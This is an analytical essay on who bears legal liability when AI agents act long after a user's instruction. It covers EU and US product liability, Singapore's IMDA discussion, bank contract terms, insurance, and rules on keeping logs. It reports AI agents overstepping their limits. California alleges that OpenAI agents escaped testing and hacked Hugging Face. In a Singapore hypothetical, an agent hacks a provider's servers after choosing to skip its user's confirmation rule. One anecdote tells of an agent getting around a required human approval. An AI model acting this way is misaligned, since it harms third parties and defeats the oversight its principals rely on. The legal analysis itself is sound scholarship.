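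An agent that changes gradually is a harder case still. Under recital 40, continuous learning can amount to a substantial modification, which takes effect when it is "actually" made. But an agent that rewrites its own memory files a little each week may have no single moment of change. *AI Agents Under EU Law* notes that existing guidance was written with separate software patches in mind, and calls the mismatch "the deepest structural tension in the current regulatory framework". It recommends that providers take regular, dated snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and policies. These would at least let a court compare the agent in January with the agent in September.

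### Proving a defect in a model that is gone

The customer must prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Once the customer has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. It can also require the vendor to present that evidence in an understandable form and to compile new documents from what it has. The court can protect trade secrets, but if the vendor refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the agent was defective.

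A court must also presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Neither is likely to help here, because few safety rules seem to cover standalone agents, and an agent that orders exactly what its owner asked for has not obviously malfunctioned.

A broader presumption is more promising. It applies when the customer shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, but technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult even after disclosure. The customer need not explain how the AI system works. The vendor can still rebut the presumption, for example by showing that its agent reliably stopped at recall notices in September.

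Delay weakens the disclosure rule because the rule covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". By April, the vendor may have deleted both the January and September models. If it deleted them lawfully, it has not refused to disclose anything, so the customer would probably have to rely on the presumption for complex cases. Other laws determine how long the vendor had to keep its logs.

### Late national laws

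The directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which member states had to adopt by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that, with less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished adopting theirs. Twelve states had prepared drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its act on 8 October, according to Januschewsky, but on 4 December Austria still had only a ministry's draft.

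When states miss such deadlines, the European Commission can begin proceedings against them. *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that it did so over several other directives in September, giving governments two months to respond. An injured person generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until the state has put it into national law, although courts must interpret existing law to fit the directive where they can. For a while, a customer in Vienna may have to argue over whether a 1988 statute covers software, which a customer in Munich does not have to do.

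The national laws will also differ a little. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to deny manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. The Finnish and Swedish proposals may make it easier for claimants to use the presumption for complex cases. Denmark plans to keep a rule requiring a distributor to prove that it did not make the product dangerous, which could matter to a shop that kept selling recalled bottles.

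### Whether software is a product in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and the states have not agreed whether software is a product. The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on product liability defines products mainly as tangible goods but lets courts include other things that people distribute and use in a similar way. In *Rodgers v Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a risk-scoring algorithm used in New Jersey bail decisions was not a product under that state's law.

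A federal judge in Florida ruled the other way in May 2025 in *Garcia v Character Technologies*, a case brought by the mother of a teenager who died by suicide after using a companion chatbot. The judge allowed product liability claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. This early ruling decided whether the case could continue, and the parties later agreed to settle. The distinction should favour people harmed by purchasing agents, because ordering 400 bottles is an action and doesn't express an idea. The vendor could still argue that it provides a service, which strict product liability generally doesn't cover.

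If the agent is a product, the customer could claim that its design was defective. Many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The customer would propose a recall check as the alternative, and the court would weigh its cost against the harm it could prevent, much as in Learned Hand's formula for negligence. In practice, a strict liability claim about design can look a lot like a claim that the vendor was careless.

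The customer could also claim that the vendor failed to warn users that the agent did not check for recalls. The long interval complicates this claim, because an owner who had forgotten the instruction by September might also have forgotten a warning given in January. A warning in June would have been more useful. The 1998 Restatement supports a duty to warn after sale if a reasonable seller would do so, given the seriousness of the risk and whether the seller can identify and reach its users. Not every state recognises this duty, but where it applies, a vendor with every customer's email address can hardly claim it couldn't reach them.

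American courts traditionally judge a design as of the date of sale. It is unclear how that rule applies to a subscription product that changes every few months. A court could treat the March replacement as a new sale, a repair or part of a continuing service. Some states also bar claims a fixed number of years after the first sale, which can create the same problem for old products as the EU's ten-year limit. As in the EU, the shop could not normally use product liability to recover the $4,800.

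The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the main question by classifying AI systems as products. It would allow federal claims for defective design and failure to warn.

State lawsuits may produce answers sooner. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. The complaint seeks damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that its ten counts include strict liability and negligence. To decide the strict liability claim, the court may have to rule on whether ChatGPT is a product.

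### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a cyberattack its agents carried out in July. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents running on experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI knew the models could behave destructively, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI responded that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

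The case is an important test of when a developer is liable for acts it did not direct. California argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" from OpenAI's own decisions, even though no one at the company told the agents to carry it out. The injured customer would want to make a similar argument against the vendor, which chose to replace the model in March and could have tested how the new one handled old instructions. California's case, however, does not involve a delayed instruction or a product liability claim. The state relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, and the agents were running on models still in testing.

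## Who bears losses that nobody could foresee

A negligence claim fails if everyone took reasonable care, and a product liability claim fails if the agent was as safe as the public could expect. If the agent still causes harm, the person harmed bears the loss unless some other rule shifts it to someone else.

A few changes to the running example produce such a case. The owner now checks for recalls on the first of every month, and the vendor tested the March model on hundreds of recall notices before releasing it. The manufacturer recalls the fluid on 14 September instead of in June and words the notice so oddly that the agent mistakes it for an advertisement. The agent places its order the next day, the shop sells the bottles within a week, and the fluid injures a customer before the owner's October check. If the manufacturer is bankrupt and the state protects innocent retailers, the customer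 may have nobody to sue.

Unforeseeable accidents are more likely when an agent acts long after the user gave the instruction, because even careful people miss something eventually. But people also learn from accidents, so harm that nobody could have foreseen at the time of the instruction may be foreseeable by the time the agent acts.

### Alice and the midnight class

The IMDA paper from Singapore discusses this problem most fully. Its working group met between March and May 2026. The paper names 27 people, including academics, government lawyers, private practitioners and staff of OpenAI, Google, Meta and the bank DBS. None of them comes from a consumer organisation, although the group discussed consumers' weak bargaining position at length. The paper makes no policy recommendations.

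The group tested the law on an invented case. Company Y offers a personal assistant that operates a computer as a person would, by clicking and typing. Y's terms warn that the agent may act unexpectedly and that users remain responsible for what it does. Alice keeps her contact and card details in a document hosted by a cloud provider, Z. She tells the agent to ask her before any sensitive or high-impact step, and repeats this instruction with every new task.

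Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent can't open the document. It hacks into Z's servers. The attack prolongs the outage, costs Z money and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. The agent's written reasoning shows that it classed the hack as high-impact and would normally have asked Alice first, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

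The hack happens only hours after the instruction, but the agent skips the confirmation because the user is away. A safeguard that depends on reaching the user gets weaker the longer the user is away. One member of the group described a real agent that had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering's approval to release the fix. He was off work in another time zone, and the agent found a way around the approval step.

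### What Z would have to prove

Under a fault-based regime, Z and the other victims would have to prove negligence, and the group found difficulties with every element. Anyone could foresee that a careless AI company might cause damage, but Singapore law also requires a close enough relationship between the parties, and Company Y had no particular connection with Z's other customers. A duty to all of them would come close to a duty to the whole world. Some members replied that companies should have such people in mind when they release products at scale and everyone expects them to patch those products.

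To decide whether anyone had been careless, the group looked at what each party controlled:

- The model developer could train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and could disclose where that training was unreliable.
- The company that supplied the browser tool had little to answer for, since the tool worked correctly, though it might have blocked websites known to be harmful.
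- Company Y could test how reliably the agent asked for confirmation, and build in ways for a person to intervene.
- Alice had to behave like a "reasonable non-technical user", and she had already added a safeguard of her own. Watching the agent constantly would have defeated its purpose.

Z had taken standard security measures. The group wondered whether companies whose systems agents use will one day have to guard against agents specifically.

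Whether a court finds causation depends partly on how far it trusts the agent's written reasoning. Taken at face value, that reasoning shows that the agent noticed Alice's rule and decided not to follow it, so a better-worded prompt from her would have made no difference. But a model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision.

Members disagreed most about foreseeability. Negligence law usually requires only that the general kind of harm be foreseeable. If a company's trading agent steals from other people's accounts, the company could therefore be liable even if it didn't foresee theft, because it should have foreseen financial loss. By that reasoning, existing law can deal with many surprising acts. Some members went further and argued that everyone who builds or uses an agent has accepted the risk, since everyone knows agents are unpredictable. Others saw the hack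 as an abnormal escalation from booking a class, and thought "the unforeseeable will happen" was too vague to define a type of harm.

The first group's position has become stronger since May. Two months after the paper appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a company in Y's position would now struggle to argue that nobody expects an agent to hack a server. But if general warnings about unpredictability made every later accident foreseeable, negligence would turn into strict liability without anyone having decided that it should.

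Most of the group thought that ordinary contract and negligence law could handle many cases, though at considerable cost to claimants. Some members thought proof would be far harder than in other complex litigation, while others thought the difficulty was normal. The group also accepted that everyone in Alice's case might have taken reasonable care, in which case Z and its customers would get nothing.

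### Liability without fault

Strict liability would compensate people for losses that nobody could foresee, but a legislature or court would have to choose who pays. One precedent is Rylands v Fletcher (1868), in which water from a reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The courts made the reservoir's owner pay without proof that he had been careless, because he had brought something dangerous onto his land and it had escaped. Some members of the Singapore group found this a useful comparison for an agent that gets out of control. Others doubted that an assistant that books classes counts as dangerous in the same way.

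The developer of a model shapes the behaviour of every agent built on it and can correct a fault in all of them at once. It can also spread the cost of rare accidents over millions of customers. If it has to pay for losses even when it was careful, it has a reason to look for safeguards that no court would have thought to require.

The main objection to making developers bear these losses is that their liability could be unlimited. One flaw in a model can affect every agent that uses it, including agents in businesses the developer has never heard of. The developer would also be liable for tasks that people set up years ago and never cancelled. Some members of the group feared that companies would withdraw from whole markets. A narrower rule would reduce the problem. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can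 carry out cyberattacks on their own.

These losses could fall on the deployer, the business that offers the agent to the public. The deployer chooses what the agent may do, earns money from it and can buy insurance. It can also see how old each customer's instructions are, which the developer of the underlying model usually can't. In October 2020, the European Parliament asked for a similar rule, under which operators of high-risk AI would be strictly liable. It proposed compulsory insurance and liability limits of €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property.

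The group worried that strict liability would create moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else will pay. This is a serious problem for standing instructions, because a user who knows that the deployer will pay for anything the agent does has little reason to reread an instruction from January. The law could deal with this by letting the deployer recover part of the money from a careless user. Another objection is that strict liability would treat a company that invested in testing the same as one that didn't. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a company whose agents cause fewer accidents pays less compensation.

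The user is one candidate to bear the loss, because they wanted the task done, benefit from it and can stop it. A business such as the shop, which is both user and deployer, could at least bear liability without fault, since it can insure itself and treat accidents as a cost of trading.

Liability is much harder to justify for Alice. She could not test the model or foresee the hack, and she had done more than most people would to prevent it. Making her liable might not help Z much either, because few individuals can pay a large claim.

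The group considered making several companies liable together. A victim could claim the whole sum from any of them, and the companies would then divide it according to how much control each had. Because a dispute over the division could take years, the law might name one company to pay first. The group found it hard to say which. The deployer seems the best choice, provided that it can recover a share from the developer.

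It also discussed ways to limit the exposure. A law could restrict strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products, cap the amount, or cut off compensation after one or two "hops" from the agent. Z would probably be one hop away and the victims of identity theft two, so a one-hop limit would exclude those victims, who are the least able to protect themselves. A law could also keep the negligence standard but make the companies prove they had been careful. That would help if evidence was missing, but not if everyone had been careful.

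### Dividing a loss of $100,000

The figures below are illustrative, based on Z losing $100,000 and everyone being able to pay. The model developer counts as the developer, Company Y as the deployer, and Alice as the user.

| Rule | Developer | Deployer | User | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, everyone was careful | $0 | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Negligence, the developer hid a flaw and Y skipped its tests | $40,000 | $60,000 | $0 | $0 |
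| Strict liability on the developer | $100,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Strict liability on the deployer | $0 | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Strict liability on the user | $0 | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Strict liability shared by the two companies | $60,000 | $40,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The same, capped at $50,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Strict liability on the deployer, which the user has agreed to reimburse | $0 | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |

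If Alice had only $10,000, strict liability on the user would leave Z with $90,000 of the loss. In the last row, a legislature has made the deployer, Company Y, liable, but Y's contract with Alice moves the cost to her. Z still gets its money from Y, because that contract cannot take away Z's rights.

### Terms that leave the loss with the customer

American banks adopted terms of this kind quickly in the autumn of 2026. Hong (2026) reports in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* that JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on 13 October that the bank was blocking outside AI agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them. If an agent gets through, the bank's website *Terms of use* make anyone who uses or enables it responsible for errors in how it interprets instructions, for its unintended actions, and for anything it does that "exceeds the authority you gave it".

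The clause applies whether or not the customer was careless, so it amounts to strict liability imposed on the user by contract. It may reach further, since it covers anyone who causes "the deployment of an AI Agent". That could include the agent's vendor, if the vendor had agreed to the terms.

Citi's new terms go further by treating everything an authorised outside agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent, the Korean journalist 송 (2026) reported in November in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*.

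Banks already applied a similar rule to people. In the May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), customers accept responsibility for transactions by anyone they appoint to use the account, including transactions the customer "did not want or intend". The appointment lasts until the bank hears that it has ended and has had a reasonable chance to act. But a customer can choose a sensible relative and talk to them, while an AI agent's vendor can replace the model inside it without asking the customer.

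Terms can also change while an instruction is running. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) applies the bank's new terms on AI agents to customers who continue to use its online services after 24 November. If an agent that a customer set up in January and forgot about logs in on 25 November, the bank could argue that the customer has accepted the new terms. The customer's reply that only a person can agree to a contract would be weak, because the law on automated contracts generally treats software as its user's tool, but a court might still ask whether the notice had reached the customer.

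Banks have more than one reason for restricting agents. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Bank of America is limiting access until it has established who is ultimately liable for payments that AI authorises, and that it wants a person to approve money leaving an account. American lenders have also told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits to accounts that pay more interest. The restrictions are incomplete. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in late October that agents the banks had not vetted were getting into accounts.

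Companies that supply agents or services for them use similar language. After Meta bought Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, it introduced terms that make users "solely responsible" for their agents' actions and omissions, according to Gizmodo's *Amid AI Agent Boom, the Tech Industry Makes It Clear*. Docker, which sells tools for running software, disclaims liability for "any action taken, Output generated, or omission by an AI Agent", in a clause that the security company PromptArmor quotes.

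The broker Robinhood combines such a clause with real protection. Its customers assume "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", but the agent trades from a separate account with a fixed spending limit and a one-tap shutoff, according to the blog XOOMAR. Someone who puts $500 in that account and forgets about it should normally lose no more than $500. For an old instruction, that limit protects the user better than a promise of compensation, because it works even if the user never looks at the account again.

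Businesses can negotiate fairer terms. IMDA's paper gives the example of a company that reviews its agent's purchases once a week and negotiates a contractual right to reverse them within the week. If the shop had made such an agreement with its supplier and reviewed its orders every Friday, it could have sent back the September bottles.

### Limits on those terms

Consumer law restricts these clauses, but only partly. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act overrides a bank's contract, and JPMorgan's and Wells Fargo's terms preserve the banks' legal duties. CFPB's *Banks’ responsibility for scams* explains that the Act protects people who promptly report stolen access to their accounts, so Citi's clause on hacking may be unenforceable against a consumer if a thief steals their login details from an agent. The Act protects consumers much less when the agent itself makes the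 unwanted payment, because they gave the agent access.

The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) fears the opposite result, that banks could have to cover AI agents' mistakes because federal rules make them liable for certain errors. It recalls an AI system that told a restaurant to cook 260 chicken nuggets. Human cooks could catch that mistake, but nobody would if another agent filled the order and charged the customer. Banks seem unlikely to bear the loss, however, when they transferred exactly the sum that the customer's agent requested, because the mistake was then in the purchase, not the transfer.

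European consumers have broader protection. Under EU law, a standard term does not bind a consumer if it creates a significant imbalance between the parties at the consumer's expense, contrary to good faith. A clause that makes users pay for every unexpected act of an agent they did not design is an obvious candidate for challenge under this rule, although no well-known ruling has addressed one. The shop could not rely on the rule because it is a business.

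Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act prevents businesses from excluding liability for death or injury caused by their negligence, and requires many other exclusions to be reasonable. That ban does little when nobody was negligent, because there is no such liability to exclude. The group left open how far companies should be able to disclaim liability for a bad outcome merely by warning that it could happen.

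Few customers will find out whether these clauses are valid, because Wells Fargo's agreement bars class actions and sends most disputes to private arbitration instead of court.

### Insurance

Insurance could spread losses that no one's carelessness caused, and IMDA's paper lists it among the subjects for further study. Some American insurers, however, are moving to limit cover for AI. Since January 2026, they have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, written by Verisk, which drafts forms for much of the industry. The broadest removes cover for injury and property damage arising out of generative AI.

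These exclusions are optional, so the shop would have to check its policy. If the policy contained the broad exclusion, the insurer could refuse the injured customer's claim because an AI agent had ordered the bottles. The shop would reply that the fluid caused the injury and that people put it on the shelf. American courts often interpret "arising out of" broadly, which favours the insurer.

Whether an exclusion applies also depends on when the insurer added it. A shop's general liability policy usually covers injuries that happen during the policy year, even if the claim arrives later. If the insurer added the exclusion on 1 January, after the injury, the shop would still have cover when the customer claimed in April. A vendor's professional liability policy usually covers claims made during the policy year instead, so an exclusion added on 1 January would apply to a claim the shop made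 in April over the September order.

### The European argument over new rules

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 in a drive to simplify EU law. On 22 October 2026, the parties that support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, disagreed in Parliament about whether to bring it back. Alex Agius Saliba, a socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", according to Stanciuc. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, said that when a phone charger explodes, people hold its manufacturer liable rather than call it innovative. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, answered that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act.

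The withdrawn directive would not have helped Z if everyone had been careful, because victims still had to prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to what the system did. Van Sparrentak's comparison with a charger points to strict liability, which is a bigger change than reviving the directive. She also wants a new act to cover the testing and development of AI, which would include incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. The new Product Liability Directive, by contrast, concerns products that have reached the market or entered use.

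Kokalari's answer doesn't address compensation. The AI Act sets out the precautions companies must take and lets regulators fine them, but it gives an injured person no right to damages. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, also maintains that the AI Act is enough to address the risks from autonomous agents. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, told Jahangir that several members of Parliament see gaps in the law. One of them is Axel Voss, of the centre-right, so the disagreement does not follow party lines exactly.

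Parliament can ask for a new law, but normally only the Commission can propose one. A proposal seems unlikely while Virkkunen holds that view.

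## What records must be kept, and for how long

When the customer's claim arrives in April, the order is about seven months old and the instruction behind it is about fifteen months old. The owner may not remember the exact wording, and nobody at the vendor has reason to remember one shop's purchase. The parties will have to rely on whatever computer records they still have.

The records a claimant needs depend on the claim. To collect its $4,800, the supplier needs little more than the order and proof that it came from the shop's account. The customer can sue the shop for negligence with a receipt and the date of the recall, and may never need to see the instruction. The agent's records matter most when someone sues the vendor, or when the shop and the vendor argue over how to divide the loss.

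### What the records have to prove

| Fact | Why it matters for the September order | Who probably has the record |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction's exact words | Whether the order was within the owner's limits | The vendor, and the shop if it kept a copy |
| Who gave it, and when | Whether it was the shop's instruction, and how old it was | The vendor |
| Later changes and cancellations | Whether the owner had narrowed or withdrawn it | The vendor |
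| The model version on each date | Whether the March replacement changed how the agent treats recalls | The vendor or its model supplier |
| What triggered the order | Whether stock had really fallen below 200 | The vendor and the shop's stock system |
| What the agent saw | Whether a recall notice reached it | The vendor, and the shop's email provider |
| Any confirmation | Whether a person approved the purchase | The vendor |

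A paraphrase of the instruction can lose the part that decides the case. Suppose the owner had typed "reorder our usual fluid as long as it's fine to sell". A log that stored only the product, the trigger and the spending limit would omit the condition about sale, which is the owner's best argument. Even the full text may not settle the matter, because ordinary wording can support both sides. Yao notes that a user may authorise broad outreach while wanting only meetings.

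Some agents can edit their own instruction files, so the text in use in September is weak evidence of what the owner wrote in January. Confirmations also need a date, because a click on 15 September shows that a person looked at the order, while a general permission from January shows only that the owner trusted the agent then.

The hardest thing to prove is what the agent saw, especially if the vendor wants to show that the agent never saw the recall notice. A missing entry proves this only if the log records everything the agent read. A log of purchases alone would not help, because the agent might have read the notice in June, during a run in which it bought nothing.

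Yao relies on the log partly because a user's intention is hard to prove from a loosely worded request, and because Yao thinks the study of neural networks' inner workings is not yet reliable enough for a court. Searching a log for the step where the agent strayed from its task works well for a job finished overnight. It is harder in the shop's case, where thousands of stock checks separate the instruction from the order and the step that matters may be one email in June. The log should also record what the agent opened and sent, because its written reasoning can mislead.

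### The AI Act's logging duties

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically "over the lifetime of the system". These records, called logs, show what a system did and when. They must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. The lifetime requirement applies to the system's ability to record, not to how long anyone must keep the records.

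Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for some biometric identification systems. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. A provider could record every action and fault but leave out the user's words, and argue that it had complied. A regulator might answer that nobody can identify the risk in an old instruction without reading it.

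Two other articles set the retention period for logs. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* reproduces the rule for providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* has a matching rule for deployers. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

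The phrase about control matters for hosted agents because the vendor usually holds the detailed logs and the deployer has only what it can download. A deployer that changed vendors in August might have no logs to keep.

None of this covers the shop's purchasing agent, which is very unlikely to be high-risk, but it would cover an agent that screens job applicants. Suppose an employer tells such an agent in January to reject anyone without a certain licence. The government abolishes the licence in June, and in September the agent rejects a qualified applicant for not having it. The applicant would want much the same records as the shop's customer, and the AI Act will eventually require someone to keep at least some of them.

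Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but less than a month before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The regulation's stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time, which made compliance harder than lawmakers had expected.

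Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls such a change a substantial modification, consistent with the Act's recitals. A private employer's hiring agent that went on sale in November 2027 might therefore never have to keep logs if its vendor's later updates were routine. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

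As in product liability law, the vendor has a reason to describe replacing a model as routine. A log should capture the change when a new model treats old instructions differently, but under this rule the vendor may have to start logging only if someone shows that the change was big enough.

### Six months from what date

Neither Article 19 nor Article 26 specifies when the six months begin. One reading is that each log entry has its own six-month period. The table applies that reading to the shop, as if the Act covered the shop's agent or the vendor had a company policy with the same period.

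| Record | Date made | Vendor may delete it from |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | 10 January | 10 July |
| The model replacement | March | September |
| The agent's receipt of a recall notice, if it got one | June | December |
| The order | 15 September | 15 March |

The vendor could delete the record of the instruction two months before the order it explains. By the time the claim arrived in April, the vendor could have deleted everything in the table.

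The text of the instruction would probably survive longer than the record of who typed it, when, and what it said before anyone edited it, because the agent needs the text to act on it. That record could disappear in July. Many owners would cancel the task as soon as they heard of the injury, which is a sensible safety measure, but if the vendor deletes cancelled tasks, the text would be lost too, and it is the best evidence of what the owner had asked for.

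On a better reading of the two articles, six months is only a minimum, and the period must suit the system's purpose. If a vendor sells an agent to carry out instructions for years, a period that ends before the agent has acted hardly seems appropriate. But a company trying to minimize compliance costs will notice the six-month minimum first.

The general duty to preserve evidence doesn't fill the gap, because in American courts it begins when a party reasonably expects a lawsuit, and nobody expected one on 10 July. If the owner heard of the injury in October and wrote to the vendor at once, the letter could save the record of the order and of any recall notice. But the records from January and March might already be gone, and a disclosure order could not recover them.

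### What stockbrokers have to keep

American brokers must keep records of waiting orders, and the required contents could nearly serve as a specification for an AI agent's log. SEC Rule 17a-3, in eCFR's *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires a memorandum of each order and "any other instruction" to buy or sell, even if nobody ever carries it out. The memorandum must show the terms, any change or cancellation, the account, the price, and who entered or accepted the order for the customer. If the customer entered the order electronically, the memorandum must note that instead.

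The memorandum also shows when the broker received the order and when it sent the order for execution, so a reader can see the interval between them. The broker must mark any order it placed at its own discretion. An agent's log could use a similar mark to distinguish a product the owner named from one the agent chose.

The rule doesn't require a record of the software's version, because its drafters had human brokers in mind. The European Commission's *General organisational requirements* (2016), which sets EU standards for algorithmic trading, requires investment firms to record when each material change to their trading software was made, what it was, who made it and who approved it. Under such a rule, the March replacement would have a dated entry naming the people who made and approved it. Firms must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order.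 If they buy the software, they remain fully responsible and must have enough documentation to comply, so it isn't enough for a firm to say that its vendor has the records.

The same standards require surveillance software that can replay past orders and transactions. Such a replay would show what an AI agent bought but would not reproduce the agent's choice. Nobody can rerun a model that the vendor has deleted, and even a model that still exists may answer differently the second time. The log therefore has to preserve the information the agent received, or at least enough to identify it.

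Retention periods in finance are much longer than six months, but they start at different points. The American periods below come from SEC Rule 17a-4, published in the eCFR as *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*.

| Record | Minimum period | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act logs | Six months | Not stated |
| A broker's order memoranda | Three years | Not stated |
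| A broker's manual of procedures | Three years | The end of its use |
| The terms of a customer's account | Six years | The closing of the account |
| Some agreements on derivatives | Three years | The end of the agreement and of all transactions under it |
| EU high-frequency orders | Five years | The submission of the order |

The rule on derivatives agreements is the best model for a standing instruction. A broker must keep the agreement for three years after it "and all transactions governed thereby" have ended. If the same rule covered the January instruction, the vendor could not delete the record before the September order, because the order is a transaction governed by that instruction.

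Rule 17a-4 is less precise about powers of attorney, which resemble standing instructions more closely. A broker must keep them for three years, but the rule's paragraph on them doesn't specify when that period starts. Unless another paragraph also applied, a broker that counted from the signing date could discard a power of attorney that a client's daughter was still using to trade.

The rule also requires a broker's electronic system either to store records in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or to keep a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion, detailed enough to re-create the original. An agent that can rewrite its own instructions needs at least such a trail. *Authorisation and operating conditions for investment firms*, the EU directive behind the trading standards, similarly requires high-frequency traders to keep accurate, time-sequenced records of all their orders,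 including cancelled ones.

Regulators wrote these rules mainly so that they could inspect licensed firms, and an injured customer benefits only indirectly. Far fewer record-keeping rules apply outside finance. The closest state rule in the US may be California's employment regulations, which since October 2025 have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years after the record is made or the personnel decision is taken, whichever is later. Counting from the later date protects an applicant whom an agent rejects under an old instruction, if the instruction counts as part of the data.

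China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, but it concerns the operation and security of networks and doesn't clearly cover what a user told an agent. Singapore's governance framework for AI agents is voluntary.

### A later start, or a longer period

To stop the record of an instruction from disappearing too early, the law could count the retention period from the last act under the instruction, or make the period long enough to cover the time people have to sue. The next table compares these options, assuming that the September order was the last. Year 1 is the year of the order, and the claim arrives in April of year 2.

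| Rule | Instruction record lasts until | Order record lasts until |
|---|---|---|
| Six months from each event | 10 July, year 1 | 15 March, year 2 |
| Six months from the last act | 15 March, year 2 | 15 March, year 2 |
| Three years from each event | 10 January, year 4 | 15 September, year 4 |
| Three years from the last act | 15 September, year 4 | 15 September, year 4 |
| Four years from the last act | 15 September, year 5 | 15 September, year 5 |

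Starting the six-month period at the order isn't enough to help the customer, because it still ends a few weeks before the claim. Either of the three-year rules would preserve both records until April of year 2. But under the EU's product liability rules, a customer who learned everything relevant on the day of the injury could sue until October of year 4. By then, both three-year rules would have let the vendor delete both records, though one rule would have done so only a few weeks earlier. The retention period has to be slightly longer than the time limit for claims, because an injury can come after the act that causes it.

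For old instructions, the date when a retention period starts matters more than its length. If *i* is the time from the instruction to the act, and *c* is the time from the act to the claim, a period that starts with the instruction must last at least *i* + *c*. For the shop, that is about eight months plus seven, or fifteen months. A period that starts with the act needs to last only *c*. The law can limit *c* by setting a deadline for claims, but *i* has no limit if the instruction never ends. If an instruction is six years old when the agent acts, a three-year period that started with the instruction will have ended three years before the act.

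Counting the retention period from the last act is difficult because some instructions never lead to an act, and a vendor can't know which act is the last while the instruction is still running. The workable rule is to keep the record while the instruction is live, and then for a fixed period after the last act or the cancellation, whichever is later. Under this rule, a vendor would have to keep the record of a forgotten instruction indefinitely unless the instruction had an expiry date.

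This rule should cover only the instruction, its edits and the history of model versions. If it covered every log entry, an agent that placed an order each week for ten years would have to keep ten years of stock checks. The record of each act can have its own retention period, starting on the day of the act.

### Cost and privacy

Text takes up little space. If the purchasing agent checks stock every hour, it runs 8,760 times a year. If each run produces 50 kilobytes of text, the logs come to about 0.44 gigabytes a year for one shop and 880 for 2,000 shops. At two cents per gigabyte a month, a typical price for cloud storage, the vendor would pay about $18 a month to store a year of logs for all 2,000 shops.

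Storage costs more if the vendor keeps everything the agent sees. With 20 megabytes of web pages and screenshots per run, the same 2,000 shops would produce about 350,000 gigabytes a year. Storing four years of that would cost around $28,000 a month, or $14 a shop. The vendor could save most of the money by keeping full copies only for runs in which the agent bought something, but that would lose the record of the June run, in which the agent read the recall notice and did nothing. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a list of the messages and pages the agent opened, with the time of each. The shop's inbox should still contain the recall notice.

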